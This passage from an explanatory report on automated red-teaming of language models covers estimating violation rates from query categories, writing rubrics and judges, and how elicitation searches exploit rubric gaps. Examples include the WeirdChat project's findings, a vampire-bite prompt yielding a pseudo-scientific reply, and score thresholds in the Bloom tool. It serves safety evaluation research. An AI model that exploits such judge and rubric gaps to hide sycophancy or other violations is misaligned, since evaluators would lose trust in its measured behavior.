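Categories also make it easier to estimate how often violations occur in ordinary use, because a developer can count how many real queries fit a description, while the probability of an exact prompt is nearly impossible to check. If a share $c$ of real queries falls into a category and a share $v$ of the answers there are violations, the overall violation rate is at least $cv$. For example, a category that covers one query in 10,000 and has a 20% violation rate accounts for 20 violations per million queries. In the earlier bound, the divergence between the category's queries and ordinary ones is $-\log c$, so 12 nats corresponds to a category containing about 6 in a million queries.

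This works only if the generated queries resemble the real ones in the category. Rahn and colleagues trained their generators on public collections such as WildChat, whose users may differ from those of a particular product. The search also maximizes an average rating rather than a rate, so a category full of mild violations could outrank one with a few severe ones.

### Who decides what counts

Every method that accepts a description of the behavior needs someone to write the description and a judge to apply it. Bias in a description is harder to see than bias in a fixed string. Anyone can read the string and think of answers it leaves out, but a description can look complete until a search finds a case its author didn't foresee.

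In one example from Li and colleagues, the rubric called for a response supporting the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The investigator's prompt was a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the model replied that the vampire's saliva contains an enzyme that alters DNA. The response supports the claim, but many readers would call it a story rather than a hallucination, and the rubric didn't mention fiction. Judges' error rates on ordinary answers don't cover such cases.

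*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), Transluce's newest project, used automated searches on six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B, and collected more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behavior. In one, DeepSeek's model replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. The searches often exploited gaps in the rubrics, especially when the behavior was hard to elicit. For instance, the first judge for self-harm counted advice to apply ice to the skin as self-harm.

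Chowdhury and colleagues split each rubric into yes-or-no questions and revised it over several rounds. A person labeled the transcripts the search had found, and a language model rewrote the rubric wherever the judge and the person disagreed, until the two agreed consistently. The researchers also sampled many answers to each prompt to measure how often the behavior recurred. It appeared in anywhere from about 1% to nearly all of the answers, so a single transcript is weak evidence of how typical a failure is.

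Human labels still require a definition of the behavior. Schwettmann notes that people find it hard to agree on what counts as sycophancy, and that many behaviors have no standard for a good response. A specification leaves similar questions open. For example, one principle Rahn and colleagues used is that the assistant should not encourage illegal behavior, but laws differ by country, and queries rarely mention one. The reward model's scores therefore depend on an assumption about what is illegal, which affects which categories rank highest.

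Even with an agreed rubric, someone has to decide what score counts as showing the behavior. Burzyński and colleagues scored answers on six criteria and required all six. For one request to Gemma 4 31B, the PRBO-trained investigators never succeeded by that standard. Their success rate would have been 96% if one criterion had been enough, and 27% if four had been. Anthropic's evaluation tool Bloom, which generates test scenarios for a chosen behavior, counts the behavior as present when a judge's score is at least 7 out of 10. A model that always scores 6 would therefore have a rate of 0%, while one that alternates between 1 and 7 would have a rate of 50%.

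Revising a rubric as Chowdhury and colleagues did is also better at removing false alarms than at finding omissions. The search looks for transcripts that the current rubric accepts, so people mostly label those. If the rubric misses some form of the behavior, the search isn't directed toward it, and nobody sees the disagreement that would lead to a correction. A reviewer could read answers that the rubric rejects. But if the missed form appears in one answer in 100,000, the reviewer would have to read roughly 100,000 answers to expect one case, and the search was meant to avoid that work.
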